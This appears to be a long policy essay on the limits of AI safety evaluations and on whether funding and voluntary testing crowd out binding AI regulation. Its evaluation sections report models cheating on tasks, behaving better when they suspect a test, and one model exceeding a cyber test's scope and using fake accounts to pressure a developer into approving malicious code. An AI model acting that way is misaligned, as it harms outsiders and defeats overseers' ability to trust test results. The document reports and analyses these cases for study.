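estimated frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

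Suppose a model refuses 98% of one kind of harmful request and 90% of another. If the first kind makes up 1 in 100 of all requests and the second 1 in 100,000, the model fails on the first kind once in every 5,000 requests, despite its higher refusal rate, and on the second once in a million. The second kind could still be the greater danger if it concerned biological weapons, so the calculation also needs a measure of severity.

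Yu and colleagues tried their approach on American teenagers' conversations with chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because it relies on assumptions about how often teenagers use each service, but it shows why a regulator would want to know who uses a model as well as how the model scores. Companies hold the best data on usage.

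### What a test can establish

Evaluations would still have limits even with better benchmarks. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

Their best example involves CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first score far understated the model's ability, and nobody could have worked out the size of the error from that score alone.

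This also makes it hard to choose the safety margin that Yu and colleagues recommend. Engineers can build a bridge to carry several times the expected load because they know roughly how much loads vary. In this case the true figure was 20 times the measured one.

For misuse by people, evaluators might in principle get close to a practical upper bound on a model's abilities, because they only have to outdo attackers and can have advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the company publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also think current evaluations fall well short of that bound. For an AI system acting on its own, even a thorough search by people may not be enough, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator brought out.

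Forecasting dangerous capabilities is even harder. Companies often test for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This gives useful warning only if they run a test after the simpler skill appears and before the dangerous one does. The gap may be too short for that, or one improvement in training may produce both at once. A steady trend, such as the growth in METR's time horizons, can suggest how quickly general ability is rising, but not when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

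Barnett and Thiergart therefore think developers must act no later than when an evaluation gives a bad result, and should not take a good result as permission to continue. Some harms may also appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Models that recognise a test

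A test of behaviour is useful only if the model would behave in much the same way outside the test. That is in doubt when a model suspects it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. In 96% of cases in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

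That figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. A model that always suspected a test, even in ordinary use, might behave as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. To find out whether suspicion distorts a result, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit of its behaviour and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change made the model look safer.

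A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related model, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding this statement made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They are still a reason to be cautious about the 4.1% cheating rate that Gray Swan's tracker gives Fable 5.2.

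*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that such awareness could weaken behavioural tests as evidence and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

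Researchers may be able to correct for some of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who reduced the effect by altering a model's internal activity while it ran. But outsiders need the developer's cooperation to do that to a closed model, so the correction has the same access problem as the original test.

### Goodhart's law and the Volkswagen comparison

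A benchmark that tracks safety well when researchers publish it may stop doing so once companies compete on it. The economist Charles Goodhart first described this problem in monetary policy in 1975.

Under Goodhart's law, a benchmark score can stop tracking safety because people rely on it, even when no one is dishonest. Suppose two companies with the same benchmark score each have 100 hours to spend on a safety problem. One spends them on the underlying fault, which raises its score by 10 points and makes its product safer. The other spends them practising the kinds of question in the benchmark, which raises its score by 30 points but changes nothing in real use. A buyer who compared the scores would prefer the second company.

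*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI is especially prone to meeting a test but not its purpose. It compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company adapted to the test and ignored the purpose of the rule. An AI developer could do the same deliberately, or a model could adapt on its own.

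A finished model doesn't ordinarily learn from the tests it takes, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they describe models as adapting while an evaluation is under way. Evaluations influence models mainly through training, when developers reward some behaviour and choose between versions by their scores. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks for GPT-4. A higher score may then show only that the model has seen the questions before.

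Models do, however, try to cheat on individual tests without instruction from their developers. The AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in its evaluations. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model was so persistent that it triggered a security alert, though the institute reported no damage. Evaluators therefore can't assume that cheating happens only when a company intends it, as Volkswagen did.

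### Remedies that need an institution

When a benchmark stops being useful, the usual response is to build a harder one. Gasser and colleagues support this but expect the same thing to happen to the new benchmark, so they would also change how people oversee the tests.

Some researchers recommend using several measures and reporting the results separately, because a combined score hides trade-offs. For example, a company checking an automated hiring system might measure how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates and whether it works in new settings. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents that optimised against a single benchmark made gains that did not generalise, which supports using several tests.

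Gasser and colleagues would also give each benchmark an expiry date, after which nobody could rely on it unless reviewers had confirmed that it still worked. Warning signs would include a sudden rise in scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and scores that improve while results in real use do not. They would require independent reviewers and several evaluators with different incentives, so that a company couldn't influence them all in the same way.

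The essay uses the Hubble Space Telescope to show why independent checks matter. Before the 1990 launch, its contractor tested the main mirror with faulty instruments, which wrongly indicated that the shape was correct. Nobody made an effective independent check, and the telescope sent back blurred pictures.

These remedies depend largely on institutions. An engineer can write a new benchmark, but withdrawing an old one while companies still advertise their scores on it takes authority. Somebody has to pay reviewers without giving them a reason to be lenient, a problem critics raise when they compare AI auditors to credit rating agencies. Reviewers also need data from companies to compare test scores with real use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in March 2026 that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped and received far less money and attention than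 testing before release.

This weakens the idea that measurement can come first and institutions later, because the measurements may lose their value before the institutions exist. Some improvements don't need a new agency, though. Without anyone's permission, benchmark designers can report how closely their scores correlate with general capability, publish the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, and list the risks they leave out.

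### What flawed tests have caught

Defenders of evaluations can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still want more testing. Most of the problems make a good result less trustworthy, but a bad result can still be strong evidence of what a model can do and will sometimes do. Evaluations that miss some dangers are therefore still worth running, provided that nobody treats a good result as proof of safety.

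The AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

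The institute published its report in August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". The card attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations but did not name the British test.

This case supports evaluation more than benchmarks. The test was meant to measure skill, and a skill score would not have revealed that the model was attacking outsiders. The institute had left internet access on, which made the discovery possible but exposed real people to the model's actions. Investigators then had to work out what the model had done and why.

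The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If they behaved better because they were aware of the test, repeating it on a newer model could miss the same danger.

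## Whether evaluation work takes money and people from reform

Even a flawed test can be worth running, unless the money and staff would have done more good in reform. Critics suspect that evaluations attract too much money and too many people, because funders can see what a test produced but often can't see what a reform campaign achieved.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how such a preference could do harm. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. If the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, a worker with limited time spends more of it on that task and less on the others, even when the employer cares just as much about them. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging their pupils' curiosity.

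Holmström and Milgrom found that a flat salary can work better than a bonus if the worker is willing to do some of the unmeasured work without one. The employer can also put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so that a bonus for the first kind doesn't draw effort away from the second.

In AI safety, funders are like the employer and grant applicants are like the worker. If funders reward results they can count within a year, a group that could either build a benchmark or campaign for a liability law will tend to choose the benchmark.

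Suppose a funder divides 100 units of money between measurable work, m, and institutional reform, i, and the benefit to society is:

benefit = 10√m + 10√i

Each further unit of either kind adds less than the one before.

| Situation | Measurable work | Reform | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Funder favours what it can measure | 90 | 10 | 126 |
| 50 new units arrive for measurable work only | 100 | 50 | 171 |
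| 50 new units arrive, and the funder also moves 20 out of reform | 120 | 30 | 164 |

With a fixed budget, favouring measurable work crowds out reform. If measurable work gets 90 units and reform gets 10, one more unit would add three times as much benefit in reform. But if 50 new units for measurable work come from donors who would never have paid for reform, reform funding does not fall. The next unit would still do more good in reform, so a funder could be right to favour it even though measurable work has not reduced its funding. If the funder also moves 20 units out of reform, some reform funding is crowded out, but society is still better off than before the new money arrived.

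In the formula, tests count as useful on their own. Someone who thinks a test does little until a company has to act on the result would value the new measurable work less. Either way, the claim that evaluation work crowds out reform depends on whether the budget is fixed.

### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, whose timetable for new laws was an argument for starting early, ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts, he estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and argued that this ratio was backwards.

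Green-Lowe went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and sorted people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He included only people working on American AI governance, and left out government employees, most professors and anyone working on technical alignment.

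He arrived at the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to 1. The ratio fell to just under 3 to 1 when he allowed for the time researchers spend talking to policymakers. He kept the list of names private, though he said anyone could rebuild it from public information.

Green-Lowe's ratio compares researchers with advocates and includes hardly any evaluators. He left out Epoch AI's 22 staff and mentioned Apollo only as a British organisation outside his American count. The ratio would rise to about 4 if Epoch's staff were counted as researchers, or fall to about 3.1 if his own ten staff, whom he also left out, were counted as advocates.

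His reasoning could still apply to evaluations, because additional specialists help less when few people can use their work. Another test may add little if hardly anyone presents the results to legislators. But evaluators also serve company engineers and government institutes, so the usefulness of their work doesn't depend only on the number of advocates.

Green-Lowe also estimated that the teams awarding AI safety grants had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He thought these teams might favour research because they understood it better and knew the researchers. He looked at the careers of staff at five large funders and found nobody who had previously awarded grants at a traditional foundation.

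The largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has since hired people with political experience. It took on a former congressional adviser in March 2026 and a campaign specialist in June, according to its staff profiles *Zachary Atran* and *Samantha Wright*. In July it appointed its first managing director of public policy, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). The four-to-one ratio is therefore probably out of date, at least for this funder.

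### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's organisation closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, drafted a licensing law and persuaded three offices to accept changes to their bills. A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that nobody really knew how much difference this work had made.

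The former employee blamed the centre as well as its funders. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Several people familiar with AI safety funding said these problems had hurt the centre more than any general opposition to advocacy, and the former employee later gave them more weight.

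But funders also set a high standard for advocacy. A clumsy campaign can turn an issue partisan or help to pass a bad law that lasts for decades, whereas failed research usually wastes only money. Some funders feared that a weak advocacy group would take up meetings with politicians that a better group could have had. The former employee doubted this, since a politician who becomes interested in AI safety after one meeting may be more willing to hold another.

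The former employee also thought funders preferred organisations with immediate, concrete results. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, but that preference put the centre at a disadvantage against every kind of research, not just evaluations. The account of the closure doesn't describe any funder choosing an evaluator over the centre.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish written criteria and score applications against them, as American homelessness programmes do. He complained that nobody had told him how many bills his centre should have influenced for $2 million, or how many officials it should have met. Clear criteria would have helped him plan, but they might also have made the underlying problem worse, because a group that earned points for each meeting would have a reason to hold more meetings whether or not they made a law more likely to pass. Green-Lowe would let funders override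 the scores if they explained why, which would reduce that danger.

### Grants for testing and grants for reform

Evaluations received a large share of one important budget, Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety research. Its chief executive, Berger (2025), reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it spent about $50 million on this research in 2024, roughly $25 million of it on better benchmarks for AI agents. An outside analysis of $28 million in recorded grants, in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), put the share for evaluations and benchmarks at 68%. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited more proposals, offering $200,000 to $5 million for each, according to its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*.

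Technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). With security and work to train and recruit people included, the total rose from $168 million to $351 million, and Coefficient Giving predicts more than $1 billion for 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Evaluations account for only part of this growth. Coefficient gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years to expand its benchmarks, data and economic research, more than twice what it had given Epoch in the previous four years. But it gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

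Policy organisations also received substantial grants in 2025. Open Philanthropy gave $5.4 million to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $3 million to the research centre GovAI and $2.3 million to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks. It also gave a think tank $11.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). These four grants total about $22 million, nearly as much as the funder had spent on agent benchmarks the year before.

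Support for AI governance work seems to have kept growing in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January, but the funder expected its giving in that area to keep growing and was moving staff from reviewing applications to looking for gaps themselves. According to its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a new U.S. policy team will support cross-party coalitions, and the funder expects its new policy grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

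Other funders are expanding too, and several support reform. Longview backed American policy advocacy in 2025 because it considered the area underfunded. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety of every kind:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Relevant interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Both evaluations and policy |
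| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Includes American policy advocacy |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Has an AI governance programme |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | One of its two donors favours liability laws and speed limits on AI |

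Some of the same money may appear under more than one funder, and several of the 2026 figures are targets.

Reform funding therefore appears to have grown alongside evaluation funding, at least since 2024. The size of the increase is uncertain because funders don't clearly separate reform from evaluation. Coefficient, for example, classes model evaluations as AI governance, so some of its governance money pays for tests. Public lists of grants can also mislead. One donor guide reported only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025, and a reader quickly named five more.

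More governance funding doesn't necessarily help campaigners, since much of it pays for research. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, though the share could have been from 1% to 15%.

Reform work might also have grown faster if funders had spent less on evaluations. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving said it still faced some choices in which one area could gain only if another lost.

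### The gap with industry lobbying

A 2026 appeal to donors compared more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety lobbying group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The comparison exaggerates a real gap. The larger figure covers federal lobbying by eleven big technology companies, which lobby on many subjects besides AI. The smaller figure leaves out other safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had a larger team, according to the former Center for AI Policy employee.

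A second, more relevant estimate is that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025, though their clients included many kinds of organisations with an interest in AI. The simplest comparison is with OpenAI, which spent $2.99 million on lobbying in 2025, nearly ten times as much as the Action Fund and up from $260,000 in 2023.

Companies and their executives have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million to spend. Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 to help elect state officials who favour AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safety legislation, but barred the group from using the money in the midterm elections. The gift equalled the former employee's estimate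 of a year's funding for direct advocacy.

Moving money out of evaluations would not have closed this gap. The $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on agent benchmarks in 2024 was a fifth of Leading the Future's budget. By the former employee's estimate, though, it would have more than doubled the money safety advocates had.

American law would have made it difficult to move money from evaluation work to reform. A charity that can offer donors a tax deduction may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. Groups that lobby without limit can't offer the deduction, and many foundations, donor funds and company matching schemes can't or won't support them.

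Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity. Under the rules for 2026, the first $25,000 earns no deduction and the rest reduces the donor's federal tax by 35%:

cost to donor = $1,000,000 − 0.35 × $975,000 = $658,750

A lobbying group would receive only $658,750 for the same personal cost. So some of the money for evaluations, like the 50 new units in the example, could never have gone to the other kind of work. But charities can still pay for policy research, legal drafting and some advocacy, so some reform work does compete with evaluations for money.

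### Why funders pay for evaluations

Critics have suggested less admirable reasons for the interest in evaluations. A funder can point to a finished benchmark, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and policy work may not change any policy. AI companies like evaluations, so the funder can expect somebody to use the result and stay on good terms with the industry. One critic argued that philanthropists should not pay for tests that companies would build anyway, especially since each new capability score gives companies something else to compete on.

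Another critic worried that evaluations are unusually easy research to start. People may build one because they feel something must be done, without deciding what anyone should do if a model reaches the threshold. This critic still wanted talented people to work on evaluations, and thought the solution was to design them better.

Some people have also asked whether funders' personal and financial ties to AI companies make them reluctant to support campaigns against those companies. One commenter who raised this thought the funders' beliefs were sincere but that such ties could still influence them. Coefficient announced a safeguard in October 2026, according to Manifund. When it and its main donor, Good Ventures, invest in an AI company, they will by default donate their shares to a malaria charity, so that they have no financial interest in the effects of the policies they fund.

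The funder's own explanation is that reform needs better tests. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argues that experts disagree deeply about how capable AI will become, but that if-then commitments can appeal to both sides because people who expect slow progress also expect the commitments to have little effect for now. These commitments depend on accurate evaluations. The funder thought that existing evaluations were too easy, that researchers understood them poorly and that outside testers lacked access.

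A critic replied that companies' safety frameworks were safetywashing, so better tests would only support ineffective governance. A staff member at the funder answered that companies were not the main audience, and that in the long term voluntary frameworks should not determine which models companies release. Governments had already used two benchmarks the funder paid for, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to test Anthropic and OpenAI models before release.

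The funder also responded to changes in how promising policy and technical work looked. Berger called progress on policy in 2024 disappointing, after the veto of SB 1047 and discussions in the US Senate that led to no significant law. Technical research had become more productive because models were now capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour. Berger regretted not having expanded technical grants sooner. If funders turn to evaluations because reform has stalled, an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the growth in testing caused reform to stall.

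Founders Pledge, a smaller funder, supported both evaluation and reform because it thought each would fail without the other. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes three evaluation grants totalling $763,000. Two paid for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needed before it gained powers to enforce the AI Act in August. The third funded work to make results from different laboratories comparable.

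The other two grants, worth about $402,000, paid for polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI Security Institute from political neglect, and for a network through which roughly 130 organisations coordinate. Founders Pledge reasoned that regulators had legal authority but too little ability to test, and that evaluation capacity would be useless if governments dismantled the institutions that used it.

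### Time and people

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says that its main constraint is now its own staff time rather than money. To speed up, it has reduced the number of approvals a typical grant needs, and it took 12 days from the first conversation to agree to give $10 million to a new mathematics institute for AI safety.

Evaluations could therefore crowd out reform by taking up grantmakers' attention, even while both budgets grow. Coefficient Giving noted in March that starting a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant to an established one. Successful evaluators can ask for more money, while the former Center for AI Policy employee thought that advocacy needed at least two organisations that didn't yet exist. The new policy team should help, because its members don't have to choose between funding a campaign and funding a benchmark. Holmström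 and Milgrom recommended separating jobs in this way.

Competition for employees is probably weaker, since evaluators mostly need engineers and scientists while campaigns need people who can persuade politicians. Training has favoured researchers. In 2025 the former employee counted more than ten fellowships for people going into AI safety research and none for people going directly into advocacy.

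A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts reported seeing only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in six to twelve months of looking. Others think the field has too few advocates whom funders trust, most of whom have at least ten years' experience. Closing an evaluation team would free money that might pay for such people, but few of the team's engineers could do the advocates' work.

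## Whether visible safety measures weaken demand for binding rules

Even if evaluations take no money or staff from reform, they could still crowd out support for it. Voters and officials who hear that outsiders already test AI companies' models may see less need for a law.

No published experiment appears to have measured this effect for AI. The best causal evidence comes from environmental policy, where researchers have tested how companies' voluntary promises change people's support for laws.

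### Voluntary programmes and environmental law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can use modest voluntary restraint to head off stricter government rules. They tested this on three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, government officials and activists affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation society.

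The experiments covered six environmental issues. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined the programme.

The effect on activists is worrying for reformers because activists put much of the pressure on legislators. The effect on officials also matters, since a law needs their support even when the public wants it.

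The number of companies that make voluntary safety commitments may affect demand for a law. While half the industry stays out, it is easy to see why a law might help, since it can bind the companies that refuse to volunteer. Once every company has joined, supporters of a law have to argue that the commitments are too weak, which outsiders may struggle to judge. This would be especially hard for AI, where even specialists disagree about what a safety test proves.

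A person may have a good reason to lose interest in a law after hearing about a voluntary programme. Suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm a year. A law would reduce the harm to 40 units but cost 50 units to comply with and enforce. A voluntary programme costs 5 units and is supposed to reduce the harm to 80. Counting harm and costs together, the law's total of 90 is better than the 100 from doing nothing, but worse than the programme's 85 if it works as promised.

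| What happens | Remaining harm | Cost of the measure | Total loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law and no programme | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Law | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Programme that works | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Programme that achieves nothing | 100 | 5 | 105 |

In this invented case, the law is better than doing nothing, and a programme that works is better than the law. But if people drop the law because they mistakenly believe in a programme that achieves nothing, society loses 15 units more than it would have with the law. With AI, people may not find out whether the programme works until after a serious accident.

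An experiment in Switzerland suggests that people distinguish between stronger and weaker promises. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 people at the time of a national referendum on the conduct of Swiss companies abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

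Good third-party evaluators could make voluntary safety measures more likely to displace laws, because they make those measures more credible. A company's claim that it tests its own models may persuade few people, but the claim is more believable with a respected outsider's name attached. Evaluators may also make the measures work better, so their net effect on safety could still be positive.

### Green nudges and a carbon tax

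A nudge is a small change that steers people's choices without forcing them, such as signing electricity customers up for renewable energy unless they opt out. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University published six experiments on whether offering this nudge reduced support for a carbon tax.

In some experiments, one group decided only whether to have the tax, while another could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. People who liked the nudge could always support the tax as well.

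| Participants and comparison | Support for the tax alone or first | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, tax of $40 a ton | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, half of whom read a mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| The other half, who read about higher living costs | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, half of whom read about the green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The other half, who read about a retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
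| General sample, tax first or nudge first | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates, tax first or nudge first | 76% | 59% |

The unrelated retirement nudge did not reduce support for the tax, so a general dislike of adopting two policies at once is unlikely to explain the result. The green nudge, the weaker policy, did reduce support for the tax, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge, which stayed around 86%.

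Chance could explain either of the two drops among the 800 people on its own, but the combined results of all the environmental experiments showed a clear effect. The effect also appeared among the public policy graduates, including when the researchers looked only at the more than half who had held a job in which they influenced policy.

Participants tended to think the nudge would work about as well as the tax, or slightly better, though the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, the researchers tried correcting this belief. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. Telling the second group how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax to 72%, and telling them instead that the government could use the carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither piece of information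 significantly changed support for the nudge.

Emily Ho, one of the researchers, concluded that governments could use nudges safely if they set realistic expectations. Evaluators could similarly state beside each test result that the company may release the model regardless. The UK government came close to this in 2023, when it said that its new institute would not label any system safe. Such a statement is easy to add, but companies also publicise test results and have little reason to repeat the warning.

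### The dispute over small measures

Two behavioural scientists, one of whom had worked on the carbon tax experiments, later distinguished policies that help individuals behave better within the existing system from policies that change the system's rules and institutions. They had spent much of their careers on the first kind and had come to fear that this work helped companies resist reform.

Their best-known example is the personal carbon footprint. The oil company BP promoted the idea in the early 2000s, and nearly 300,000 people used its online calculator in 2004. The two scientists argued that the campaign made climate change look like a personal responsibility and drew attention away from taxes and regulation. They also doubted that small measures achieved much. Nudges reported in academic journals had an average effect of 8.7%, compared with only 1.4% across 126 trials by two large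 American government teams.

An AI evaluation differs from a nudge because it examines a company's product and doesn't require consumers to do anything. But the two scientists warned that enthusiasm for nudges could change what officials accept as good evidence, and that part of their argument still applies well to AI. A government can send two versions of a letter to thousands of taxpayers and compare the results, but it can rarely give half the population a new legal system. If officials insist on experiments, they will tend to choose policies that can be tested that way. In AI, officials could then come to prefer countable results, as critics say funders do.

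One critic, who had worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the US government, could not recall a case in which a measure aimed at individuals had stopped a broader reform. This critic thought surveys about hypothetical policies revealed almost nothing about legislation, which depends on complicated procedures and interests. Small measures might even alert officials to a problem and so lead to larger ones.

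That experience deserves some weight, since the experiments measured opinions rather than votes. But an official who works on proposed regulations would have trouble noticing if voluntary measures kept a subject off the agenda, because nobody would have proposed a regulation on it.

Other critics relied on research into spillovers, which occur when doing one thing makes a person more or less willing to do another. A 2021 meta-analysis found no consistent overall spillover between different kinds of environmentally friendly behaviour. So a person who recycles more doesn't reliably become more or less likely to save energy.

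That meta-analysis is good evidence against the claim that small measures always displace large ones. It is weaker evidence about support for laws, because it covered people's behaviour and intentions. A 2019 meta-analysis found a small negative spillover on policy support. In a Japanese field experiment, households asked to report what they had done to save energy also became less supportive of a carbon tax.

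The critics also described small measures that had helped larger ones. A charge for plastic bags in the United Kingdom increased public support for other charges, including one on plastic bottles. Research on automatic enrolment in pension schemes, a classic nudge, contributed to a 2022 US law requiring many employers to use it. Because the bag charge was compulsory, it is better evidence that a modest law can prepare people for a stricter one than that a voluntary promise can. Supporters of AI evaluations hope for something closer to the pension case, where researchers develop a method and legislators later require it.

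The critics' most relevant example for evaluations may be that drawing attention to rising global temperatures increased support for climate policy among liberals. A temperature record measures a problem, whereas a nudge offers a partial solution. Evaluations can do either, since news that a model lied to its testers describes a problem, while news that a company has a testing programme can sound like a solution. Experiments on nudges and voluntary programmes are therefore a better guide to the effects of news that sounds like a solution than to the effects of news that describes a problem.

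### When company action builds support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action can increase support for legislation. They ran two studies of politically contested practices, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens or using wood from sustainably managed forests. After a company announces such a change, people might conclude that business is already dealing with the problem, or they might realise for the first time that there is a problem to regulate.

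Announcements could raise support for a law requiring the practice, but the effect depended on people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggested that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a proposed law to the public.

Dana and Nadler's findings need not contradict those of Malhotra and colleagues, because the laws in the two sets of experiments differed in how far they went beyond the voluntary action. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory. A company that already sells only cage-free eggs has shown that the practice is affordable, which removes an objection to the law. Malhotra and colleagues compared modest voluntary programmes with much more demanding regulation, including a proposed ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

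If the same difference holds for AI, voluntary testing could make a testing law easier to pass but licensing or strict liability harder to introduce. A legislator might think it reasonable to require all companies to test their models because the leading ones already do, but see no need to license companies that test so carefully. Voluntary testing would then help campaigners who want mandatory testing and hurt those who want a ban.

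Companies' interests may also change once they have paid for a voluntary measure. Dana and Nadler note that a company might adopt costly standards hoping to trigger a law that imposes the same costs on its rivals. They add that regulators sometimes demand more from companies that have presented themselves as responsible, because those companies have shown they can do more. An AI company with an expensive testing programme could therefore support a law that requires its rivals to run similar tests, but oppose one that would let regulators demand more of it.

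### What people say they want for AI

In surveys, people consistently say they want AI regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Average support for regulation was strong in all seven countries.

Lundgren and Tallberg then used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A proposal could aim to promote safety or innovation, leave the rules to governments or technology companies, and apply nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

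Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They preferred government rules to company rules by only about 3 points. This preference came from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred company rules. On workplace AI, respondents as a whole had no clear preference between the two.

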